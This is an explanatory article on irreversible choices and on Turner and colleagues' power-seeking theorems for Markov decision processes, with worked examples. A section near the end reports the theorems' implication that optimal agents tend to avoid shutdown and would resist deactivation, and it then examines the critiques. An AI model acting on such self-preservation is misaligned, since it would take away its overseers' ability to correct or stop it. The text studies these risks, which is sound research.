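# Irreversible decisions and distributions over utility functions: when optimal policies keep options open

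## What makes a choice irreversible, and what does a distribution over utility functions stand for?

An irreversible decision is one whose effects nobody can later undo, such as flooding a valley behind a dam or deleting the only copy of a file. Economists, decision theorists and computer scientists treat these decisions separately because no later choice can correct a mistake. Whether an agent should avoid or delay such a decision depends on what the agent wants. The usual way to express this is a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to outcomes the agent prefers. The agent then picks the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of the option's possible results, weighted by their probabilities.

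A probability distribution over utility functions can stand for two things. It can describe many agents who each know exactly what they want but whose utility functions vary widely, in which case we can ask whether most of them would avoid irreversible steps. It can also describe a single agent's uncertainty about which of several utility functions it should serve, in which case we can ask whether that agent ought to wait. The answers can differ even when the distribution is the same. Both questions matter particularly to AI safety researchers, who worry about machines that resist shutdown or break things that nobody told them to protect.

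### States, actions and goals

The standard model for such questions is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states that the world can be in, a set of actions, and the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. A reward function is a utility function in a particular form: it assigns a number to each state, and the agent adds up the numbers over time. The discount rate γ, a factor between 0 and 1, multiplies reward that arrives one step later, so that an agent with γ near 1 is patient. Starting from state s₀, a policy is therefore worth

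E[R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …],

where R is the reward function and s₁, s₂ and so on are the states that follow. An optimal policy gets the highest expected total for a given reward function. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, fix the states, actions and probabilities and leave the reward function open, which lets them ask how optimal behaviour changes as the goal varies.

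A cut-down version of one of their graphs has five states: Start, End, Junction, X and Y. From Start the agent can go to End or Junction. End is a terminal state, meaning no action can leave it. From Junction the agent can go to X or Y, and from then on it can stay where it is or move between X and Y any number of times. No arrow leads back to Start or Junction.

Whether the optimal policy goes to End, which the agent can never leave, depends on the discount factor γ as well as the reward function. If the reward is 1 per step at X, 0.6 per step at End and 0 elsewhere, X gives more reward per step but takes one step longer to reach. With γ at 0.5, the total discounted reward is 0.6 for going to End and 0.5 for going to X, so the optimal policy goes to End. With γ at 0.9, the totals are 5.4 and 8.1, so it goes to X. The optimal choice changes at γ = 0.6.

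### Getting back: chance, time and cost

In this model, a choice is reversible if the agent can reach the earlier state again. In an ergodic MDP it always can, because some policy leads from any state to any other. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) says informally that in such an environment "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". It notes that most algorithms for exploring an unknown environment assume ergodicity, but most physical systems lack it. For example, a model helicopter does not recover on its own from a crash, and a careful skier avoids the slope into a valley that has no lift.

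Reversibility comes in degrees. *There Is No Turning Back* (2021), which studies agents that learn to recognise irreversible steps, defines an action's degree of reversibility as the highest probability, over all policies, of returning to the state in which the agent took it. An action with degree 1 is reversible and one with degree 0 is irreversible. One version of the definition counts only returns within K steps, and the other counts returns at any time. The two can differ greatly, because a return that takes ten thousand steps doesn't help an agent with only a hundred left.

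One can also fold time into the score. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, define the reachability of state y from state x as

max over policies of E[gᴺ],

where N is the number of steps the agent needs to get from x to y and g is a discount factor for reachability, at most 1. If the agent never arrives, the term counts as zero. With g at 0.9, a certain return in three steps scores 0.729. So does an 81 per cent chance of returning in one step with no hope afterwards, which most people would regard as a far riskier position. Setting g to 1 removes the dependence on time and leaves the best chance of ever getting back.

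Moldovan and Abbeel call a policy safe at level δ if, whenever somebody recalls the agent, it can return to a home state with probability at least δ. Two of their counter-examples matter for any definition of this kind. In the first, a safe policy and an unsafe policy take the same action in the same state and differ only in what the agent does afterwards, so the action can't be labelled safe or unsafe on its own. In the second, the agent could be in either of two environments, each with a different route back, and it doesn't know which one it is in. Moldovan and Abbeel count the trip as unsafe because they require a single return policy that works well enough across everything the agent believes possible.

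Reversible actions also differ in how much they cost to undo. Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions*, study planning problems that list an action's possible outcomes without their probabilities. They distinguish the lowest cost at which the agent might get back to its earlier state from the worst-case cost of a plan guaranteed to get it back. In their example of a shopping agent, every action costs 1 except sending back delivered goods, which costs 10. Adding an item to the cart costs at most 1 to undo. Undoing an order costs 3 if the goods have not shipped, because the agent must cancel, search again and refill the cart. If they have shipped, the agent must send them back instead of cancelling, and the total is 12. Both totals assume that the item does not sell out while the agent is adding it to the cart. If it does, the agent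 must search again, and this can happen any number of times, so the worst-case cost has no finite limit. The agent still gets back eventually, assuming that an action repeated forever produces each of its possible outcomes infinitely often.

Canonaco and colleagues then ran their tests on the 1,871 actions of an existing benchmark suite. They found a possible way back for 900 actions. Of these, 383 had a guaranteed way back at bounded cost, and another 506 had a guaranteed way back but no established bound on its cost. Because 504 of those 506 come from a single problem domain, the proportions mean little outside this suite. The tests proved 158 actions irreversible and left 813 unclassified. Reversibility was thus hard to establish for over two-fifths of the actions, even though the planner has a complete and correct model of the world in these problems.

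Requiring that the agent be able to restore the whole earlier state is usually too strict a test of reversibility. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, observes that because time is linear, any loss is in a sense irreversible. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent in a grid pushes a box aside and can push it back, but it then stands on the other side of the box and cannot restore the exact starting position. Few people would call that push irreversible. It is more useful to call an action irreversible if it permanently prevents the agent from restoring the earlier state, or the features of it that matter.

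The words "that matter" introduce a judgement. Manson (2007) separates thermodynamic, medical and economic senses of "irreversible" and asks whether each is purely descriptive or partly evaluative. Reachability in an MDP looks purely descriptive only because whoever built the model has already decided which differences count as different states. An agent acting in the world has no predefined set of states, and each of its actions permanently changes something.

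### Harm, size and lost options

Irreversibility is different from harm, though people often use "irreversible" as if it meant "bad". *There Is No Turning Back* mentions that an irreversible step can be positive when it permanently removes a risk. Destroying the last stock of a dangerous virus would be an example. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to break eggs to make an omelette, which nobody wants it to avoid. Harm can also come from something reversible, as when a day's power cut ruins a factory's week even though the power comes back.

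The size of a change is also separate from whether it can be undone. Rearranging all the furniture in a house is a much larger change than chipping a cup, but only the chip is permanent. An agent that breaks one vase and an agent that breaks a hundred have both made the starting state unreachable, so a measure based only on whether the agent can return gives both the same, maximal score. Krakovna and colleagues note that an agent penalized this way has no reason to stop after the first vase.

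The distinction that causes the most trouble is between irreversible steps and steps that reduce options. In the five-state graph, moving from Junction to X is irreversible because the agent can never return to Junction. But the agent loses very little, since X and Y were the only places it could have settled after reaching Junction, and it can still reach both. Moving from Start to End is also irreversible, and it rules out every other state. Both moves have degree of reversibility 0. Options can also shrink temporarily without an irreversible step, as when a saver locks money into a one-year deposit and cannot use it until the year ends. Showing that agents tend to keep their options open therefore does not show that they avoid irreversible steps.

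### A button

A smaller example isolates the choice between acting now and waiting. An agent can press a button now and get outcome A permanently, or wait one period and then choose either A or B permanently. Waiting multiplies the value of the chosen outcome by d, a number between 0 and 1. The utilities of A and B, written a and b, are drawn independently from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1.

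Pressing yields a, while holding yields da or db, depending on the later choice. Every path ends in a commitment. Holding only keeps B possible for one more period, and it reduces the payoff by the factor d.

This description specifies the distribution but not what the agent knows, so the problem is still open. An agent that knows a and b can directly compare a with d times the larger of the two, but an agent that knows only their distribution has to compare averages. Those averages also depend on whether the agent will learn a and b before the period ends, because a choice between A and B is worth more to an agent that can tell which is better.

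### Whose distribution?

A distribution over utility functions can describe an observer's ignorance. For example, an engineer may know the environment in which a system will run but not the exact reward function its builders will choose. Turner and colleagues introduce their distributions as "our prior beliefs about the agent's reward function". The agent is a random agent, meaning that it knows its own utility function and only the observer is uncertain about it. The observer then asks for what share of draws from the distribution a given action is optimal. The theorems of Turner and colleagues, and their measure of a state's options, POWER, concern agents of this kind, though the theorems also cover the case where the reward function is known.

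A distribution over utility functions can also represent an agent's own beliefs. The agent does not know which of several utility functions it should serve, so it uses the probabilities it assigns to them to decide what to do. For example, a household robot might not know whether its owner cares more about speed or about keeping a vase intact.

A designer may instead want to protect a list of goals. One penalty that Krakovna and colleagues discuss uses a set of arbitrary auxiliary reward functions, which represent goals other than the agent's task and help measure what its actions make impossible. The penalty is based on how much the agent's actions have changed the highest total reward attainable under each function. Each function's weight sets how much protection its goal gets. The weights are not probabilities, and nobody needs to have these goals.

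The five-state graph shows how much the optimal choice can depend on what the distribution stands for. Suppose γ is 0.9 and two reward functions are equally likely. One gives 1 at X and 0 at Y, the other gives 0 at X and 1 at Y, and both give 0.6 at End. A random agent knows which function it has, so it goes through Junction to the state that gives 1. Its return is 8.1, compared with 5.4 at End, so every random agent avoids the terminal state. An uncertain agent has the same two functions with the same odds but never learns which is correct. For this agent, X and Y each give an average of 0.5 per step, for an expected return of 4.05, so it should go straight to End, which it can never leave. If it would learn the correct function at Junction, it should go there instead, for an expected return of 8.1.

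The general relation behind these numbers is

max over policies of E[value] ≤ E[max over policies of value],

with both averages running over the reward functions. An uncertain agent that learns nothing must choose one policy for all the goals at once, which gives the left-hand side, here 5.4. Random agents each choose a policy for their own goal, which gives the right-hand side, here 8.1. The uninformed agent in fact behaves exactly like an agent with one known reward function, namely the average of the two, because expected totals are linear in the rewards. Being unsure does not by itself make it cautious.

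Random agents and an uncertain agent can also choose differently because of the stakes. Suppose that delaying gains 1 point under nine of ten equally likely goals and loses 20 under the tenth. If each agent's goal is drawn at random from the ten, about nine in ten agents will delay. A single agent unsure among the ten would lose 1.1 points on average by delaying, so it should act now. Expected utility accounts for the size of each goal's gain or loss, which a claim about most goals leaves out.

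The designer's list doesn't depend on either calculation. If "be at X" and "be at Y" are on it, the agent incurs a penalty for entering End because doing so makes both unattainable, no matter how much reward its real task gives there or how certain it is of that task. If the list leaves out a goal that somebody cares about, the agent can make that goal unattainable without penalty. An agent that stays out of End under such a penalty may do so only because of the penalty, so its behavior is not evidence about what agents with random goals would do without one.

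## Do most utility functions favour keeping options open?

Omohundro and Bostrom argued that agents with very different goals would still want some of the same things, such as staying switched on and having resources, because these help with almost any goal. Bostrom called this the instrumental convergence thesis. Other researchers, including LeCun, objected that they were attributing human drives to machines that need not have them. Turner and colleagues made the question mathematical by asking for how many reward functions, in a given environment, it is optimal to keep options open. They prove that it is optimal for most reward functions if the environment has certain symmetries. Here "most" refers to a count over a particular set of reward functions, not the probability that an agent somebody builds will have such a goal.

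### One outcome against two

In the five-state graph, the agent goes either to End for good or through Junction to X or Y. Suppose that each state's reward is drawn independently from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1, and that the agent maximises its long-run average reward per step. It passes through Start and Junction at most once, so only the reward of the state where it settles affects the average. End, X and Y are equally likely to have the highest reward of the three, so one third of agents with rewards drawn this way go to End and two thirds go to Junction.

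The branches also differ in average reward. An agent gets 1/2 on average at End, but at Junction it can pick the better of two outcomes, and the larger of two uniform draws averages 2/3. This average reward equals the share of agents that choose Junction, also 2/3, because the chance that a uniform draw falls below any number t between 0 and 1 is t itself. If Junction led to n outcomes, both figures would be n/(n + 1), so with 99 outcomes only one random agent in a hundred would choose End.

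Impatience weakens the tendency. An agent with discount rate γ prefers Junction if End's reward is less than (1 − γ) times Junction's reward plus γ times the better of X and Y. The share of random agents for which this holds is

1/2 + γ/6.

That is 65 per cent at γ = 0.9 and about 58 per cent at γ = 0.5. At γ = 0 the agent considers only the reward of the next state, and End and Junction are equally likely to have the higher reward. *Generalizing the Power-Seeking Theorems*, a blog post on an earlier stage of this work, states the general rule that there is no instrumental convergence at γ = 0 in a deterministic environment with independent and identically distributed rewards.

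### Options as a list

The fork was easy to solve by symmetry. In a larger environment, calculating the share directly means finding the volume of the set of reward functions that satisfy a complicated system of inequalities. Turner and colleagues avoid this by comparing the branches themselves, which requires an exact list of what the agent can do.

They describe each policy by its visit distribution, which records how much discounted time the agent spends in each state:

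f(γ) = Σ γᵗ × (probability of being in each state at time t),

where the sum runs over t = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The result is a vector with one entry for each state. With γ at 0.5, going from Start to End gives 1 for Start, 1 for End and 0 for the rest. Going through Junction to X and staying there gives 1 for Start, 0.5 for Junction and 0.5 for X. To get a policy's total discounted reward, one multiplies each entry by that state's reward and adds up the products. The environment fixes the list of visit distributions, and the reward function only determines which item on the list comes out highest.

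The terminal state End has one option. Start has seven: one through End, and six through Junction, because the agent can enter at X or Y and then stay, move across and stay, or alternate forever. Four of the seven are never strictly best. An agent that alternates between X and Y gets a weighted average of their two rewards, so it could always do at least as well by staying at the better one. The same is true of an agent that visits one and then settles at the other. Turner and colleagues call such options dominated. A non-dominated option is strictly better than every other option for some reward function at some discount rate, and Start has three of these, which are settling at End, at X or at Y. Dropping the dominated options never changes the best attainable total, so the theorems can ignore them.

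### POWER

The second figure in the fork, 1/2 against 2/3, is an instance of the measure that Turner and colleagues call POWER. They start from a philosophical view on which power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. If V*(s, γ) is the highest total discounted reward attainable from state s under reward function R, then its average over a distribution of reward functions measures this ability. They make two corrections and define

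POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)],

where the average E runs over the reward functions, whose values must lie within fixed bounds. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for being in s now, over which the agent has no control. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns a total into a reward per step, so that the measure doesn't grow without limit as γ approaches 1. In the five-state graph with uniform rewards, End has POWER 1/2 and Junction has POWER 2/3 at every discount rate.

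Their own illustration has a terminal state and two pairs of states. In the left pair the agent can stay in one state, but whenever it moves to the other it has to come straight back. In the right pair it can stay in either state. With uniform rewards, the terminal state has POWER 1/2, and each state of the right pair has 2/3. The left-hand state where the agent can stay has

(2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ),

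which is 0.61 at γ = 0.5 and falls towards 0.58 as γ approaches 1. The value is below 2/3 because, when the other state on the left has the higher reward, the agent can collect that reward only every second step. The three states keep the same order at every discount rate strictly between 0 and 1. No state can have more POWER than the expected value of the largest reward anywhere. A state reaches that limit if the agent can get from it to every state in one step, for certain, and can stay wherever it goes.

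Empowerment, an older measure of an agent's options, is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach in n steps in a deterministic world. Turner and colleagues show that empowerment can depend on whether n is odd or even. It can also give the same score to two positions when only one of them lets the agent choose its intermediate stop and its final stop independently. POWER distinguishes these positions because it measures the value of whole paths. However, POWER assumes that the agent finds the best policy for each goal. Turner and colleagues point out that there is a policy under which you choose the winning lottery ticket, but it seems wrong to say you have the power to win the lottery.

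An action seeks more POWER than another if the expected POWER of the next state is at least as high. POWER is an average of optimal values, but this does not guarantee that optimal policies seek it, as a counter-example from Turner and colleagues shows. One action leads to a position with access to three long-run outcomes and POWER 3/4. The alternative leads to a position with access to two of the three and POWER 2/3. With uniform rewards and γ = 1, the first action is optimal for one third of the random agents and the alternative for two thirds. Most agents want one of the two outcomes that both positions offer, and for them the position with more POWER is a detour. Agents do well on average from a state with high POWER, but going there may still not be optimal for most of them.

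### What "most" counts

All these figures depend on the distribution. If every reward function in it gives 1 at End and 0 elsewhere, End has the highest POWER in the graph and every agent goes there. A sceptic can therefore answer any claim about typical agents with a reward function that makes the terminal state optimal, and call the choice of distribution arbitrary. Turner and colleagues respond with a claim that holds for every reward function and does not need a favoured distribution.

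The orbit of a reward function is the set of all reward functions obtained by permuting which states get which rewards. The function that gives 1 at End and 0 elsewhere has an orbit of five members, one for each state where the 1 can go. With γ at 0.5, going to Junction is better for the three members with the 1 at Junction, X or Y, and going to End is better only for the member with the 1 at End. The two moves are equally good if the 1 is at Start.

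"Most" means that no orbit goes the other way. For two quantities g and h that depend on the reward function, such as the best totals attainable through two different actions, g ≥ₘₒₛₜ h says that in every orbit

(number of members with g > h) ≥ (number of members with g < h).

Orbit members for which the two are equal count for neither side, and a tie satisfies the definition. Turner and colleagues compare it to a vote among the orbit's members that the larger branch can't lose.

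The sizes of the rewards often don't matter. If the five states all have different rewards and the agent cares about its long-run average reward, the orbit has 120 members. End has the highest reward of the three places to settle in 40 of them, and X or Y has it in the other 80. These counts are the same whether the rewards are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 or 1, 2, 3, 4 and a million.

The same definition works for distributions over reward functions, since they can also be permuted. A distribution that draws every state's reward independently and identically stays the same under any permutation, so its orbit has one member and a "most" theorem becomes an ordinary comparison of probabilities. This connects the orbit counts to the two thirds of random agents in the fork. If we know the reward function exactly, the theorems describe most of its permutations, but the function itself may be an exception.

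Turner and colleagues note in a footnote that they weight every member of an orbit equally, though some members might be specified more often in practice. Designers usually try to write a good reward function, and they don't assign its values to states at random. Majorities for separate comparisons also don't guarantee a majority for the whole ranking. The terminal state may have less POWER than the left-hand pair under most members, and the left less than the right under most members, but these need not be the same members.

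### Matching reward functions in pairs

The proofs pair reward functions. Suppose that at some state the agent can take action a, which opens the larger branch, or action b, which opens the smaller one, and that some swap of states, φ, turns every option behind b into an option behind a. Swapping the rewards in a reward function R in the same way gives the reward function φR, and applying φ again restores R.

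Now take any R for which b is strictly better. Write best(a, R) for the highest total the agent can get by starting with a. Then

best(b, φR) ≤ best(a, R) < best(b, R) ≤ best(a, φR).

The middle inequality is the assumption that b is better under R. The last holds because the larger branch, a, contains a copy of everything behind b, and under φR that copy has the rewards that b had under R. The first holds because under φR the smaller branch has only the rewards that its copy had under R, and that copy was only part of what a offered. So a is strictly better under φR. Since φ maps different reward functions to different reward functions, each member of the orbit that favours b has its own partner that favours a. Therefore, at most half of the members that favour either branch favour b.

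If the agent also has other actions, the swap must not change the states those actions can lead to. The other actions then have the same value under R and φR. If b was at least as good as all of them under R, then a is at least as good as all of them under φR.

In the fork with long-run average reward, there are two possible swaps, End with X and End with Y. Each reward function that makes End strictly best has one partner that makes X strictly best and another that makes Y strictly best, so reward functions that favour X or Y outnumber those that favour End by at least two to one. *Generalizing the Power-Seeking Theorems* concludes more generally that a symmetry occurring twice makes the favoured action at least twice as likely. The post no longer contains its original proof sketches because the full proofs turned out to be more involved. In the published paper, Turner and colleagues still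 list as an open question whether a million such swaps guarantee a stronger tendency than one.

### More options, at any discount rate

Proposition 6.9 applies the argument to single actions. Let F(s, a) be the set of visit distributions from state s that begin with action a, and F(s, b) the set that begin with b. The proposition requires that F(s, a) contain a copy of F(s, b), meaning that some swap φ of states gives

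φ·F(s, b) ⊆ F(s, a).

It draws two conclusions, each with a further condition, and both hold at every discount rate from 0 to 1. If the agent can't return to s after taking b, then

expected POWER after a ≥ₘₒₛₜ expected POWER after b.

If the agent can reach the states behind a and b only by taking one of these actions at s, or an action with identical effects, then

probability that a is optimal ≥ₘₒₛₜ probability that b is optimal.

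For a single known reward function, each of these probabilities is either 0 or 1. If F(s, a) also contains a non-dominated option that the copy leaves out, the reverse statements fail for γ strictly between 0 and 1, so in some orbits strictly more members favour a than favour the alternative.

In the illustration with the left and right pairs, the agent reaches each pair through an entrance state. Swapping the left-hand states with the right-hand ones turns every path on the left into a path on the right. The agent can also stay in one of the right-hand states when it can only pass through the matching state on the left. Going right therefore tends to be optimal and tends to seek POWER. Turner and colleagues suggest that the same reasoning applies to a robot that could break a vase, since breaking it leaves fewer options.

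The five-state graph does not meet the requirement, even though Junction leads to more outcomes than End. An agent that goes to End collects End's reward from the first step onwards. No path through Junction matches this, because the agent must spend one step at Junction before it can settle. As an example of how much that step can matter, suppose three of the five states have a reward of 3, one has a reward of 2 and one has a reward of 0. These rewards can be assigned in 20 ways, which together form one orbit.

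| What the agent maximises | End strictly better | Junction strictly better | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted reward, γ = 0.5 | 9 | 7 | 4 |
| The same, if it may also stay at Junction | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| Discounted reward, γ = 0.9 | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Long-run average reward | 2 | 8 | 10 |

At γ = 0.5, more of these reward functions favour the dead end than the branch with two outcomes. Most of the rewards are high, so an agent at End usually has little to gain by going elsewhere, while an agent that goes to Junction may have to pass through a bad state. If the agent may also stay at Junction, swapping End with Junction gives the required copy and the result is a draw, which is all the proposition guarantees for any one orbit. With a single 1 and four 0s, the same graph still gives Junction its three-to-one majority. For an agent that discounts, it is therefore not enough to count the outcomes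 behind each branch. The states it passes through, and when it reaches them, must also match. Turner and colleagues call the symmetries that Proposition 6.9 needs "hard-to-satisfy".

### Larger sets of long-run outcomes

An agent that cares only about average reward can ignore the path it takes to the states where it ends up, so Theorem 6.13 does not require the paths to match. It replaces visit distributions with recurrent state distributions, which give the long-run share of time the agent spends in each state. Multiplying a visit distribution by 1 − γ and letting γ approach 1 gives a recurrent state distribution. From Start there are four, of which the last is dominated: always at End, always at X, always at Y, and half the time at each of X and Y.

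Let D and D′ be two sets of these long-run patterns, all available from the same state s. The theorem has two conditions. D must contain a copy of D′ under some swap of states. And no state that appears in D or D′ may appear in any of the remaining non-dominated patterns, so that the swap leaves those patterns untouched. Then

probability that a pattern in D is optimal ≥ₘₒₛₜ probability that a pattern in D′ is optimal,

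where "optimal" means giving the highest average reward. If D has a further non-dominated pattern outside the copy, the reverse statement fails. In the five-state graph, D′ is the single pattern of staying at End, and D is the other three. The conditions hold, and the last row of the table is an example of the result.

Environments with a regular layout often satisfy these conditions. Turner and colleagues give the example of a robot that can move reliably among three similar rooms. The possible long-run patterns then fall into three matching groups, one for each room, and a route to two of the rooms offers a larger set of patterns than a route to the third. Irregular randomness can break the match, because patterns whose probabilities differ slightly are not copies of each other. Turner and colleagues leave "almost similar" sets to future work.

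The theorem describes where agents end up but not which action they take to get there. At a fork, the action determines where the agent can end up. If actions a and b lead to separate sets of long-run patterns, and a's set contains a copy of b's, then a tends to be optimal and also tends to seek POWER. Turner and colleagues think such forks are reasonably common where actions are irreversible.

Results for average reward do not automatically apply to a very patient agent that still discounts. POWER changes continuously with γ, so an action that strictly seeks more POWER at γ = 1 also does so when γ is close enough to 1. Turner and colleagues leave open whether the same holds for the probability of being optimal. In 10 of the table's 20 cases, End gives exactly as much reward as the better of X and Y, so an agent that maximises its average reward is indifferent. In six of those ten, Junction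 gives less reward than End, so a discounting agent prefers End because it would lose a little reward on the way through Junction. The count is then 8 to 8 for any γ between 2/3 and 1, however close to 1.

### Avoiding any single resting place

Corollary 6.14 applies the theorem to a single state in which the agent can stay forever. Suppose that from s the agent can reach state x for certain and remain there, and that it can do the same with at least one other state. Then

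probability that some pattern other than "stay at x" is optimal ≥ₘₒₛₜ probability that "stay at x" is optimal.

The reverse statement fails if there is a third such state. The proof swaps x with the other state. D′ contains only the pattern of staying at x, and D contains all the others, so there are no patterns outside D and D′ for the swap to change.

The words "for certain" matter because two possible destinations count as two options only if the agent can choose between them. Suppose the only alternative to End is a coin toss that puts the agent in X or Y for good. Its expected average reward is then halfway between the rewards of X and Y. If two of the three states have a reward of 1 and the other has 0, End is better in two of the three arrangements. If one state has a reward of 1 and the other two have 0, the coin toss is better in two of the three. Which choice is better in most arrangements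 therefore depends on the orbit. The same is true if the alternative to End forces the agent to alternate between X and Y forever, since the average reward is the same.

The corollary is about where an agent stays, so the agent may still visit states that it tends not to stay in. Turner and colleagues give the example of a robot that could idle in the middle of a room. For most reward functions, it is optimal for the robot to spend the long run somewhere other than that exact spot, but it may well pass through. An agent that enters a terminal state can't leave, so for terminal states the corollary gives the stronger conclusion that optimal policies tend to avoid entering at all.

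### Pac-Man and the off switch

Turner and colleagues apply the corollary to the video game Pac-Man, in which ghosts chase the player. They keep the game's rules of movement but allow any reward function in place of the usual score. In the position they consider, the player dies at once by going left but can reach thousands of other long-run patterns by going elsewhere. If the ghosts move deterministically, a policy that can reach another resting state reaches it for certain, as the corollary requires. For most reward functions, it is therefore optimal for an agent that maximises average reward not to go left, even though most of these functions look nothing like the original score.

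"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" models death in Pac-Man as a "game over" screen that shows the final configuration of the maze, so dying in different places leads to different terminal states. Many of the alternatives to dying immediately are therefore other deaths. An agent may avoid the ghost on its left so that it can die later, with the maze in a configuration that gives it more reward. The result is that optimal policies tend to delay entering a terminal state while more of them are still available, which is a weaker tendency than staying alive indefinitely.

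Shutting down an AI system has the same structure if the model represents shutdown as a terminal state, since a running robot can usually settle into many different states and a switched-off robot has only one. Turner and colleagues conclude that in many such situations policies that maximise average reward tend to avoid shutdown, and that such agents "would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible". *Generalizing the Power-Seeking Theorems* quotes an earlier version of the argument, in which this holds however complex the preventive action is.

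That addition depends heavily on average reward, under which a finite delay does not affect the agent's score. Suppose that in the fork the agent must pass through k states instead of one before it can choose between X and Y, and rewards are again independent and uniform. The share of random agents that avoid End is then 1/2 + γᵏ/6. With k = 20, it is about 64 per cent at γ = 0.99 but only 52 per cent at γ = 0.9. A long struggle to stay switched on is therefore worthwhile for well over half of goals only if the agent discounts rewards little over the length of the struggle.

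The count also treats shutdown like any other state, so across an orbit the reward that a designer attaches to shutdown is equally likely to land on any state. A designer who wants the system to accept shutdown can give that state a high reward, and the theorems would imply only that most reshufflings of this reward function favour avoiding shutdown. Turner and colleagues reply that it may still be hard to find the members of an orbit that don't encourage harmful power-seeking, though they don't prove this. They also caution that their results don't prove that superintelligent machines will seek power, since trained systems seldom act optimally or observe the whole state of their environment. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, examines how far such theorems bear on the likelihood that AI will soon threaten humanity. Turner later became much more critical. In a May 2023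 note on his blog post *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, he called the post correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment", because it gives an unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in training.

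## Do optimal policies avoid irreversible steps, or only the loss of options?

The theorems compare the options that each action leaves open, and the result does not depend on whether the agent can undo either action. Suppose an agent at a fork must go left or right and can't come back, so both choices are irreversible. Left leads to five states where it can stay forever and right leads to two, and each state's reward is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. An agent that maximises its long-run average reward settles in whichever of the seven states has the highest reward, and each state is equally likely to be that one. So 5/7 of agents with rewards drawn this way, about 71 per cent, go left.

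Letting the agent stay at the fork changes little. There are then eight places to settle, and only one agent in eight likes the fork best. The other seven in eight leave by a one-way exit, although staying would keep all eight places available. Each agent knows its reward function from the start, so it gains nothing by keeping access to places it doesn't want.

Irreversibility instead matters in the theory because it often keeps the outcomes reachable through two actions separate. Turner and colleagues need that separation to predict which action most agents take. If the agent could return to the fork from either branch and take the other, both actions would give access to all seven states.

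An irreversible step can also leave the agent no worse off. Suppose a door locks behind the agent and leads into an exact copy of the room it left. If every reward function gives matching places the same reward, the agent can do exactly as well in the second room as in the first, whatever its goal. This no longer holds if each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. If each room has two places to settle, the agent can choose among four places before it goes through the door but only two afterwards, and its expected average reward falls from 4/5 to 2/3.

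### How much a reversible step can cost

POWER and reversibility are linked in one direction. Suppose the agent can get from state s to state s′ in one step for certain, and back again in one step for certain, and that all rewards lie between b and c. Proposition 5.5 of Turner and colleagues then gives

|POWER(s, γ) − POWER(s′, γ)| ≤ (c − b)(1 − γ).

If rewards range from 0 to 1 and γ is 0.99, the two states differ in POWER by at most 0.01.

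To see why, consider an agent that has moved from s to s′. It can spend one step going back and then do whatever it would have done from s, so

POWER(s′, γ) ≥ (1 − γ)E[R(s)] + γ POWER(s, γ).

The detour loses at most one step's worth of reward, which has weight 1 − γ in a measure of reward per step. Swapping s and s′ gives the other half of the result.

A larger drop therefore means that the agent can't be certain of undoing the step at once, though it may still be able to undo it slowly. If the way back takes k steps, repeating the argument limits the drop to (c − b)(1 − γᵏ). With γ at 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, a drop of 0.1 means that any certain way back takes at least 11 steps. For a fixed k, the limit shrinks to zero as γ approaches 1, so at γ = 1 any drop means that no certain way back exists.

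An irreversible step does not always lower POWER. In the five-state graph, the agent can never return to Junction after moving to X, yet both states have POWER 2/3 at every discount rate. Someone who watched only for falls in POWER would miss this step.

The inequality for s′ depends only on the move from s′ to s, so it holds for any move the agent can make with certainty, including a one-way move. Such a move can raise POWER by at most (c − b)(1 − γ). For a very patient agent in a deterministic world, each step either leaves POWER roughly unchanged or lowers it, so "seeking POWER" means taking the step that loses the least.

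### Giving up options deliberately

Even the narrower claim that optimal policies avoid losing options fails for some single steps. Ofer, a forum commenter who debated the paper with Turner, proposed a row of states, ending in shutdown, in which the agent can either stay or move to the next state. With five states, uniform rewards and γ = 1, POWER is 5/6 at the first state, then 4/5, 3/4, 2/3 and 1/2. Every move forward is irreversible and reduces POWER, yet 4/5 of random agents at the first state move on because the state they like best is further along. The fraction is 3/4 at the second state and 2/3 at the third.

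Turner accepted that most agents progress along the street, but replied that this is consistent with the theorems because most agents still don't end up in the last state (only one in five does in this example). The theorems don't predict the individual moves because they require the two actions to lead to separate sets of outcomes, and an agent that stays for now can still move on later. He agreed that the paper needed to explain this condition better.

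The detour example from Turner and colleagues works in a similar way. In it, the action that seeks more POWER is optimal for only a third of random agents. Three states, P, Q and R, are enough to reproduce it. Going north takes the agent to P, and going northeast takes it to Q. The agent can stay in any of the three states, and it can move from P to Q and from Q to R, but not back. It can therefore settle in any of the three from P, but only in Q or R from Q.

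An agent that likes P best must go north. For an agent that likes Q or R best, going north only adds a step at P, so it loses roughly the difference between its best reward and P's. So one third of agents go north, and two thirds go northeast, after which they can never reach P.

That loss occurs only once, so it doesn't affect a long-run average. An agent that cared only about its average reward would be indifferent between the two routes unless it liked P best, so going north would be optimal for every such agent. The one-third and two-thirds figures use the policies that remain optimal as γ approaches 1, for which a single step of delay can determine which route is optimal. Turner and colleagues also prove that north tends to seek more POWER across every orbit, not only when rewards are uniformly distributed. An action can therefore tend to seek POWER without tending to be optimal.

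### The vase dispute

Ofer and Turner's longest argument was about a vase. Turner and colleagues had used Proposition 6.9 to suggest that leaving a vase intact is better for most goals, since a robot that breaks it has fewer options left. Ofer objected that an agent has no reason to avoid breaking the vase if its reward function doesn't depend on the vase. Turner replied that breaking the vase is optimal for fewer reward functions. An agent can do strictly more with an intact vase, including breaking it later, so one can permute a reward function for which breaking it is optimal into one for which it isn't.

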